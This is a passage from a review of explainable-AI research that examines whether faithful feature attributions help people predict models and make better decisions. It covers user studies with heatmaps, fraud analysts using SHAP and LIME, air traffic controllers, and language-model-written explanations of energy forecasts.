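A method has to pass each stage before moving to the next. Developers can carry out the first three with existing data, so the order saves clinicians from spending time on poor explanations. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks because they expect them to differ between applications.

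They demonstrated the first three stages on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion in a known position. They compared two heatmap methods: Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what changes, and Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better and also had higher fidelity. In this example, the order of the two stages made no difference.

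In another of the researchers' examples, a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this information has high fidelity and low plausibility. Under the proposed order, the heatmap method could fail the second stage because it correctly reveals a dangerous flaw, and clinicians would never see its output. A less faithful method that highlighted the lungs or the breast tissue would pass that stage. The third stage should reject it, but that would leave no method to reveal the flaw.

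Testing fidelity first would avoid this problem without taking more of clinicians' time. Low plausibility would then be a reason to investigate the model rather than discard the explanation. Lago and colleagues advise evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which fits this order better than the one they propose. The change would not help where faithfulness tests conflict, since developers would still have to choose which test to trust.

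*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* suggests using agreement as an intermediate measure. Developers would check whether explanations look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. A fraud analyst could then treat a strange list of features as a warning that the model may be wrong about that payment. The goal would be for agreement to vary with the quality of the output, rather than to be high in every case.

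However, a display could meet this goal without describing the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this display because they would trust the sensible-looking explanations and doubt the others. The display would be useful as an indicator of confidence, but an operator who used the highlighted words to justify a decision or work out what to correct would be relying on words chosen at random.

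## Whether more faithful attributions improve understanding

People can use an accurate attribution only if they understand it, and they are unreliable judges of their own understanding. Researchers therefore often measure understanding by forward simulation, in which participants try to predict the model's output. Someone who has worked out the rule a model follows should be able to apply it to new cases.

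### Predicting the model's output

A typical experiment has a training phase, in which participants see cases with the model's outputs and explanations, and a test phase, in which they guess the outputs for new cases. If $\psi(x)$ is a participant's guess for case $x$ and $f(x)$ is the model's output, the result is the share of test cases where $\psi(x)=f(x)$.

Researchers can show or hide the explanations during the test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hid them because an explanation can give away the answer. A heatmap that coloured every predicted wolf red and every predicted husky blue would let people guess every prediction correctly without teaching them how the classifier works. But hiding the explanations tests what people learned from past cases, whereas an operator usually sees the attribution for the current case.

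Some researchers use a program to make the predictions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures faithfulness by how accurately an automated evaluator predicts a model's behaviour in new situations from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats predictability as a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor is a person or a language model. A program is cheaper than a group of participants, but it may use information that people overlook. A good result then shows that the explanation contains the information, but only an experiment with people can show whether they can use it.

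### Early comparisons of whole methods

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people on an online marketplace for small tasks and analysed responses from about 240 people in each of three image classification scenarios. The first classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts could not easily tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

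Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. One group saw no explanations, and a control group saw heatmaps of eye-catching areas, produced without using the classifier. Colin and colleagues defined the utility of a method after $K$ training images as

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)},$$

where the top line is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations and the bottom line is the accuracy of people who trained without them. The table gives the combined result for the three rounds. A value above 1 means the explanations helped, and bold marks differences from the group without explanations that were statistically significant.

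| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Smoothed gradient | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The researchers then compared utility with faithfulness, measured by the deletion test. More faithful methods were not more useful, and in the two scenarios where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Six methods per scenario are too few to rule out a modest positive relationship.

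Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox heatmaps failed because they showed people where to look but not what to look for. A heatmap may correctly highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their length or their shape matters. In support of this, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) also found that heatmaps helped people learn about some features a network responds to but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

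In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. They saw each photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and most groups also saw a visual explanation. Their accuracy correlated weakly with three computed metrics. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs. The correlations for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for the other attribution method tested were between −0.12 and 0.07.

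All three metrics compare the heatmap with a box that people drew around the object, so they measure plausibility. This result is therefore not evidence against faithfulness metrics, though researchers sometimes cite it that way. A control condition in the same study is more relevant to faithfulness. One group saw heatmaps from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier. On everyday photographs this group was right 72.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for Grad-CAM and 72.4 percent for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Since heatmaps unrelated to the classifier worked about as well as real ones, participants were probably relying mainly on their own judgment of the photographs.

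*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 166 people could estimate a classifier's accuracy on 12 kinds of object after seeing three heatmaps for each. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that mostly traces edges) and 21.3 with LIME. Yet Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven computed metrics, including deletion, where it scored 0.069 against about 0.127 for the other two (lower is better).

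Kares and colleagues also compared heatmaps within each method. For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates. But better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates for LIME, as were better scores on monotonicity, another measure of faithfulness, for Guided Backpropagation. These associations rest on only 12 kinds of object, and the statistical model did not account for some kinds being harder to judge than others, so one or two unusual kinds could have produced them.

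None of these studies can isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods they compare also differ in other ways. Grad-CAM produces smooth coloured patches, Guided Backpropagation produces fine outlines, and LIME cuts out whole segments. People may do better with Grad-CAM because its patches are easier to read, even if another method describes the network more accurately. Colin and colleagues found signs of this in the husky scenario, where the most useful heatmaps were also the simplest, as measured by how well their image files compressed.

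### Changing only the correctness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the appearance of the explanations constant and varied only their correctness. They generated artificial time series, each a randomly wandering line of 200 points, and added a 30-point peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) at a random position. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the added one by eye.

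A heatmap over the line marked the stretch that supposedly decided the class. In the fully correct condition, it covered the true stretch. In the others, the researchers slid it to one side until 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped the true stretch. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing at every level to make the heatmaps look like real attributions. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so it could stay on screen during the test without giving away the answer.

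The supposed AI in the experiment followed the rule that generated the data and was not a trained model, so the correct explanation was known exactly, as in the known-answer tests of attribution methods. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to one of the four levels. Each participant predicted the AI's answer in 20 training cases, with feedback after each one, and then in 20 test cases without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

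| Overlap with the true stretch | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues checked whether the drop in accuracy was statistically significant and whether they could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, equal to two extra errors in 20 cases. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100 percent, and lower at 70 percent than at 85. Between 70 and 55 percent, they found no significant drop and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

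The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Mild errors might therefore make no difference, or they might lead participants to get about three more cases in 20 wrong. This matters for choosing between methods, because Baer and colleagues think real methods may differ by about this much.

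They interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent overlap, below which further errors stop mattering, but a steady decline would look much the same. The steps from 100 to 85 and from 85 to 70 percent lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points. By 70 percent, accuracy was so close to chance that it had little room left to fall. Moderate errors were clearly enough to remove most of the benefit. At 55 percent overlap, participants did barely better than chance, even though the heatmap still covered the midpoint of the true stretch.

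Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the overall trend of the line and the position of the highlighted area. Some participants may have learned to associate a shape under the heatmap with a class without being able to describe it. Short written answers are also hard to classify, and the two researchers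 who coded them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

At 85 percent overlap, seventeen people described the right rule, but only eight of them got at least 16 cases right. Some of the errors may have occurred because the heatmap partly covered the wrong peak or valley, in which case knowing that peaks and valleys matter does not help much.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, where accuracy was close to guessing, 40 and 37 percent, respectively, still agreed. Answers to the five survey questions had correlations with accuracy from 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly near zero at the other overlap levels. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings were informative mainly among people who predicted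 well. A satisfaction survey would therefore be least reliable for incorrect attributions, which most need checking.

### What the overlap measure leaves out

Sliding the heatmap sideways isolates the effect of correctness from those of complexity and appearance, which comparing whole methods cannot do, but it creates only one kind of error. A real attribution might spread credit over irrelevant features, miss one of several important ones, or show the wrong direction for a feature's effect on the score, and these errors could affect people differently.

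The overlap percentages also do not correspond to scores on tests that remove features. A developer who improves a method's deletion score cannot tell whether the gain is equivalent to moving from 70 to 85 percent overlap or is too small for anyone to notice. Baer and colleagues chose overlap because they could set it exactly, and they leave open whether it measures the same property as the removal tests.

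Every participant saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether the displaced heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. In the husky scenario, people who saw the uninformative control heatmaps did slightly worse than people who saw none. That suggests a misplaced explanation can harm performance, although the control had little effect on the leaves.

### Simulating what a task needs

A faithful attribution may be right for one task and wrong for another. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose finding out by simulation before paying for an experiment with people. Their procedure, XAIsim2real, has three main steps:

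1. Build attributions that have a chosen property and are otherwise as faithful as possible.
2. Train a simple program, called a proxy user, to perform the task with each kind of attribution.
3. Test the most promising differences with people.

They compared attributions optimised for faithfulness alone with attributions that were also sparse (most features get zero), robust (similar cases get similar attributions) or both. The proxy user was a decision tree with at most two levels. It learned from ten examples and saw rounded numbers, to imitate what a person might pick up in a short session. For forward simulation, one version combined only the two largest attributions with the case's values, as someone in a hurry might.

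In their experiment with people, Nofshin and colleagues used a fictional clinic for extraterrestrials, where participants could not rely on medical knowledge. They recruited 287 people and analysed data from the 156 who passed comprehension checks, with a median of ten participants for each combination of task and attribution. Each participant had ten training cases and 30 test cases.

| Task | Question for the participant | Best attribution in simulation | Result for all participants |
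|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Did the doctor use a trait that the rules forbid? | Faithful | Faithful beat all three alternatives |
| Counterfactual simulation | Will the risk score rise or fall if one measurement changes? | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Forward simulation | Will the diagnosis be healthy or sick? | Faithful and sparse, about equal | Faithful beat only sparse and robust combined |
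| Forward simulation under time pressure | The same, with a timer | Sparse | No predicted difference confirmed |

Faithfulness helps in the forbidden feature task because a small but real contribution still breaks the rule, and a sparse attribution may round it down to zero. In counterfactual simulation, faithfulness to the score's behaviour near a case can hurt. For example, the invented score $x+2\sin 2x$ rises overall but has ripples. At $x=1.5$ the slope is about −3, so a locally faithful attribution suggests that raising $x$ will lower the score. But raising $x$ to 4.5 increases the score from about 1.8 to 5.3. A robust attribution ignores the ripples and gives the right direction.

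In total, seven of the 17 differences the simulation predicted appeared when all participants were included, and none appeared in reverse. Among the better-performing half in each condition, 13 of the 17 appeared, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers selected those people by the outcome they were measuring. The researchers also deliberately included test cases in which the proxy user had succeeded only with the favoured attribution, which made the predicted differences easier to find.

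According to their written strategies, some participants with robust attributions did well in the counterfactual task by ignoring the attributions and working out the scoring rule from the training cases. Robust attributions barely change from case to case, so they may have been easier to ignore. If so, the simulation picked the right attribution, but people did better with it partly for a different reason than in the simulation.

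XAIsim2real is not yet ready for a system like the merchant's fraud model. Nofshin and colleagues wrote the scoring functions themselves and chose ones in which faithfulness, sparsity and robustness would conflict. For a function they treated as unknown, they generated random attributions and kept the best, but the results were too similar to compare.

### Predicting the model and judging the case

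Forward simulation tests whether people can predict the model's output, but a fraud analyst already has the score on screen and needs to know whether the cardholder placed the order. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the AI was always right, so predicting its output meant predicting the correct answer. With a real model, the two differ when the model is wrong, which is when an operator is most needed. If a model is right on 75 of 100 payments, an analyst who predicts it perfectly and follows it will get the other 25 wrong.

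*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two tasks using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. In one experiment, participants learned each meal's true fat content and predicted whether the AI would classify fat as more than a given percentage of the meal's nutrients. In another, participants made that judgement themselves with the AI's recommendation. The explanation was either a list of ingredients the AI had recognised or four photographs of meals it had classed as similar.

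People predicting the AI trusted and preferred the similar meals, while people making their own decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the decision-makers were better at spotting the AI's mistakes with the similar meals. The reversal was in trust and preference, so it does not show that accuracy in forward simulation fails to predict good decisions. It might still fail to because, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest, predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it.

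Baer and colleagues accept that success in forward simulation may not carry over to decisions, but they call it a minimal requirement. They argue that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice if they cannot help people predict a model in a simple, controlled task. This is reasonable when the benefit depends on understanding the model, for example when an operator has to recognise that the model is relying on the wrong evidence. But an attribution could also help by pointing out a mismatched address that the analyst had missed, even if the analyst cannot predict how the model will score the next payment.

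In the photograph study by Nguyen and colleagues, one kind of explanation helped people without showing them which features the model used. It showed them three similar training images from the predicted class, so they could check the label against real examples. They judged 76.1 percent of the everyday photographs correctly, compared with 72.6 percent for people who saw Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, which most participants did not know well, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 57.2 percent. Results from lay people may therefore not carry over to experts, whose decisions have to be measured on their own work.

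Forward simulation is closer to the operator's job when that job is to judge the system. An air traffic controller supervising an automated agent, for example, needs to anticipate when it will leave two aircraft too close together. A compliance officer also judges the system, but needs to know whether a lending model uses a forbidden feature. The forbidden feature task matches that job better than predicting the model's next decision does, because a model can use a feature illegally even if the feature changes few outcomes.

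## Whether attributions improve operators' decisions

Testing whether an attribution improves decisions requires comparing operators who see the model's score and the attribution with operators who see only the score. A 2018 trial by Scott Lundberg and colleagues lacked this comparison. Five anaesthesiologists looked at recorded data from operations and judged whether the patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a system that displayed a predicted risk and SHAP values than without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that nobody in the trial saw the predicted risk by itself, so the prediction alone could account for the whole improvement.

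### The first fraud experiment

Jesus and colleagues included the missing comparison when they tested attributions with the online merchant's three fraud analysts. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments using only the transaction details, then 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 with the score and an attribution from each of three methods. The researchers selected only payments the model was uncertain about, half of them fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or reject them.

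| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

When the analysts saw the model's score, they did barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their accuracy was higher with each of the three attribution methods, but still below the 62 percent they reached without the model. At best, the attributions recovered some of the accuracy that the analysts lost when they saw the score.

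Even this partial recovery is uncertain, because Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any attribution method and the score alone. They had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, and the largest gain was 8.7 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, but the original results do not support this.

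The analysts' opinions were a poor guide to their results. They rated TreeInterpreter's explanations the most useful, although their accuracy was lowest with that method.

### Percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same analysts, using payments they had not seen. They kept the real fraud rate of about 15 percent and let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also stopped using accuracy as the main measure, because it weights a missed fraud and a rejected customer equally and ignores the size of the payment.

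Their alternative, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring in. Let $H$ be the honest payments, $B$ the honest payments that the analysts rejected, $M$ the frauds they approved, and $v_i$ the value of payment $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{PDR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{i\in B}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{i\in M}a\,v_i}{\sum_{i\in H}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}.$$

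The researchers chose the four parameters from transaction data and conversations with the analysts:

- $\lambda=3$ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of the current payment.
- $\beta=0.5$ is the chance that a rejected customer does not complete the purchase another way.
- $\delta=0.1$ is the chance that a rejected customer never returns.
- $a=3$ is the cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the payment, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud.

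The published formula gives the cost of missed fraud the wrong sign, so missing a fraud would lower regret. The version above corrects the sign and fits the published results.

With these values, an honest payment is worth four times its amount, rejecting it loses 0.8 times its amount, and approving a fraudulent payment loses three times its amount. If an analyst reviews five payments of $100 each, of which four are honest, perfect decisions would bring in 4 × $400 = $1,600. A single mistake lowers accuracy to 80 percent whether the analyst rejects an honest payment or approves the fraudulent one, but the first mistake loses $80, a regret of 5 percent, and the second loses $300, a regret of 18.75 percent.

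Accuracy is especially misleading at a realistic fraud rate. Approving every payment in the second experiment would have been right about 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition. But if frauds and honest payments had the same average value, approving everything would have had a regret of about 13 percent, worse than the analysts' results.

The researchers assume that the senior analyst decides correctly, so an escalated payment adds nothing to regret. Instead, they add ten minutes to the decision time. Escalating every payment would reduce regret to zero but greatly increase decision time, so readers have to consider the two measures together.

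### Regret and time with each display

The second experiment had seven conditions with 500 payments each. In two of them, analysts saw placebo explanations, which look like attributions but have no useful content. One placebo listed features picked at random. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address. If real attributions help because of what they contain, they should help more than the placebos.

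The last column of the table shows approximately how long the analysts themselves spent, calculated by subtracting the ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment from the published mean time.

| Information shown | Regret | Mean time | Escalated | Time without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 43.8 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 38.1 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 48.1 s |
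| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 48.8 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 42.1 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 49.1 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 52.6 s |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that no attribution method had lower regret than the score alone or the random features. The differences in regret between the attribution methods and the score alone were not significant, even at a lenient level of 0.10. They plot 90 percent confidence intervals as error bars but don't report the values.

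The regret figures are uncertain because they depend on a small number of frauds. With a fraud rate of 15 percent, 500 payments include about 75 frauds. If all payments had the same value, each missed fraud would add about 0.18 percentage points to regret, so four or five more missed frauds would explain the gap between 8.9 percent for the score and 9.7 percent for TreeSHAP. Real payments vary in value, which makes the figures more uncertain. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that attributions reduce losses, but it could easily have missed an improvement of one percentage point, which would cut the merchant's losses from these decisions by about a ninth.

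The evidence on decision time is stronger. Compared with the score alone, decisions took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). These estimates barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between analysts and for the value of the payment. Decisions also took about six seconds longer with LIME, but this difference was not statistically significant.

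Much of the difference in time comes from the ten-minute penalty assumed for each escalated payment. The analysts escalated about 16 of the 500 payments with TreeSHAP and 11 with the score alone, which adds six seconds to the average. The remaining ten seconds were probably spent reading and checking the attribution. The score saved 28 seconds compared with the details alone, but about 22 of those seconds come from fewer escalations and so depend on the assumed penalty.

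The penalty also seems to explain why decisions in the placebo condition, with random features, were faster than with TreeSHAP. Without the penalty, the times are 49.1 and 48.1 seconds, so the analysts apparently spent about as long on payments with random features as on those with real attributions, and escalated fewer of them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest instead that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then.

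### Confidence without better decisions

After each decision, the analysts rated how confident they were. They were sure 24 percent of the time with the score alone, 27 percent with TreeSHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. A merchant that chose a display by the analysts' confidence would therefore have chosen LIME, which also had the highest regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance.

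They did notice that the placebo explanations were poor. They rated the available information much lower with random or irrelevant features than with no explanation, even though they had the same transaction details and score. But recognizing the poor explanations did not measurably improve their decisions. They did not escalate more of these payments, and their regret was about the same.

In interviews described in Amarasinghe and colleagues' preprint, the three analysts reported using the attributions differently. One said the attributions could point to parts of the data worth checking. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and double-checked them, but expected to speed up after learning to trust them. The analysts asked for evidence of how accurate the explanations had been on past payments, and for a screen that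 showed the important details together, without scrolling. The second request suggests using attributions to arrange the transaction details instead of adding another list to read.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The score reduced accuracy from 62.0 to 51.0 percent in the first experiment but raised it from 76.6 to 82.2 percent in the second. Both experiments used the same analysts, merchant and model, so the result depends heavily on the design of the experiment.

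The fraud rate is one likely cause. The analysts were used to a queue in which most payments are legitimate, and approving most payments works badly when half are fraudulent. Chance may also have contributed, since the first experiment used only 200 payments for each of the two conditions compared.

Even the accuracy gain in the second experiment was worth little to the merchant. With the score, the analysts rejected fewer honest customers (12.0 percent, down from 18.7) but caught almost the same share of frauds (49.3 percent, up from 48.6). Missed frauds cost more than rejected honest customers, so regret fell only from 9.5 to 8.9 percent, and the change was not significant.

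The second experiment also has limits. The three analysts were the merchant's entire team for this work, so the results describe that team well but are weak evidence of how other analysts would respond. All three went through the conditions in the same broad order, starting with the transaction details, then adding the score, and then the attributions, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Practice or fatigue could therefore explain some of the differences. The share of payments approved rose from 80.8 percent with the score alone to 83.1 percent with TreeSHAP and over 85 percent with both placebos, which might reflect a drift towards approving more.

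The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment. At work they hear about their mistakes, so over months they might learn which attributions to take seriously. The experiment could not test this because it included only one or two sessions with each display.

### SHAP values for checking alerts

An earlier study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), had many more participants but no professional analysts. Participants judged whether a model's alerts were correct. In the first of two experiments, the model had classified people as earning over $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates judged whether each classification was right. They answered once after seeing five features and the model's confidence, and again after seeing the SHAP values.

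Accuracy was 59 percent before the students saw the SHAP values and 61 percent after. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which the fraud studies did not. It ruled out a difference of five percentage points, the size considered large enough to matter, so SHAP values made no meaningful difference to accuracy for these students on this task. Mental effort, measured on a separate set of cases, showed no meaningful difference either.

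The first experiment showed only five features, however, so an attribution had little to highlight. The second used 13 features to predict whether secondary school pupils would pass mathematics, and its 57 participants were mostly graduate students. The researchers again found no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP values could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

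The participants' written reasons did change. For one pupil, SHAP gave a large value to the number of absences. Only two of the 20 people who didn't see the SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who did. Attributions can therefore draw attention to a feature that people would otherwise overlook. This helps if the feature is good evidence about the case, but a model can rely on a feature that isn't.

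### Air traffic controllers who preferred no explanation

An air traffic controller has less time to study an explanation than a fraud analyst. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested an algorithm that proposes how to keep aircraft apart in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024). The participants were 11 experts (mostly instructors) and 10 students near the end of their training. They watched a 45-second simulation of a conflict, studied a display for up to a minute and then drew their own solution.

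One display showed only the proposed routes and instructions. A second added a heatmap of the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. A third, the storyboard, presented the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the latest moment to act. The study shows how controllers respond to extra information about why a system recommends something, although none of these displays is a feature attribution.

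All 11 experts preferred the plain display, which had no explanation. They said it was simpler and let them decide faster, and that the heatmap could hide important information on the radar screen. Of the ten students, six said they would use the plain display in future, three the heatmap and one the storyboard. Participants reported understanding the solution better with the plain display than with the storyboard.

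Hurter and colleagues measured performance through participants' opinions, using four questions about whether the tool would help people work faster, more accurately or more easily. They did not report whether the routes that participants drew were safer or more efficient. The experts were also more familiar with displays like the plain one, so habit may explain some of their preference.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared the plain display with the heatmap, apparently in the same experiment, since the number, ages and sexes of the participants match. They estimated mental workload from electrical activity in the brain and found it slightly lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), for both experts and students. The heatmap may have made the solution easier to understand, or participants may have examined the solution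 less carefully. There is no way to tell which without a measure of decision quality.

The two papers contradict each other on whether people wanted to use the heatmap. Both combine answers to the same two questions, one about liking the interface and one about wanting to use it in future. Cartocci and colleagues report higher ratings for the heatmap (p = 0.048), while Hurter and colleagues report higher ratings for the plain display (p = 0.033). These results cannot both be true of the same answers, so neither is good evidence about acceptance.

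### When operators want an explanation

Controllers may want explanations at other times. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imagined system that recommends how to resolve conflicts. All eight wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven wanted one when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted explanations to learn from the system or to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently. The controllers needed explanations less when they already agreed with the recommendation.

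Reports and training happen away from the radar screen, where controllers have time to read. An experiment that measures only decisions made under time pressure would miss any benefit explanations have for reports and training. The interviews, however, show what controllers think they need, which may differ from what would help them.

Fennedy and colleagues also describe an earlier project that did show controllers feature attributions, to help them understand predicted take-off delays. Red and green bars, similar to those on the fraud analysts' screen, showed what increased or reduced the delay. Controllers preferred an attribution tool called DALEX to SHAP and LIME, but criticised all three because the selected features had little operational relevance. In another project, controllers' responses depended on whether a recommendation matched their own way of resolving conflicts, and giving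 them more information about the system had no clear effect.

Process engineers raised a similar objection in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026). Their system explains the settings that an optimiser recommends for machines that crush ore between two rollers. It calculates how much each change in the ore or the production targets contributed to a new setting, and a language model turns the numbers into text. In one example, the optimiser recommends lowering the pressure by 3 bar. A coarser product target accounts for a reduction of 3.5 bar, and coarser ore accounts for an increase of 0.5 bar.

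Three experts gave informal feedback. They found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. One had no background in SHAP and could not follow the section explaining what the values meant. The researchers then put a one-sentence summary first, removed the raw SHAP values and rounded 166.8 bar to 165. These changes make the text easier to use, but no group saw only the recommended settings, so the feedback cannot show whether the explanations led to better decisions.

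### Written explanations of energy forecasts

Turning attributions into fluent text might help operators who cannot read them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such text on forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, a language model received the forecast and its SHAP values and wrote an explanation of up to 200 words. In earlier research, texts produced this way had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity.

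The researchers ran five experiments with 2,730 judgments. Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers, so the results are not evidence about how operators would behave. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but they raised the models' reported confidence. A placebo text raised it too, which suggests that the presence of text mattered more than its content. When the input was unlike anything in the training data, the explanations made the language models less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable.

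In one of the experiments, the models had to classify a forecast's error as below 5 percent, from 5 to 15 percent, from 15 to 30 percent, or higher.

| Information given | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Features and forecast | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| With SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| With the forecasting model's overall accuracy | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| With both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| With both and the written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

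In this experiment, most of the extra confidence came from combining the SHAP values with the accuracy figures. The text added only 0.11 points, which was not significant. The task may also have been too hard to reveal any benefit. The error was between 5 and 15 percent in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing that answer would have been correct 48 percent of the time, more often than the models were with any set of information. The SHAP values explain how the forecast arose, but may contain little information about how wrong it is.

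### The value of an explanation as a better payoff

An attribution may fail to improve decisions because the case contains too little evidence for anyone to do better, because the operator already knows what the attribution shows, or because the operator does not use the useful information it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to distinguish these causes. It cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, which found that providing an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality.

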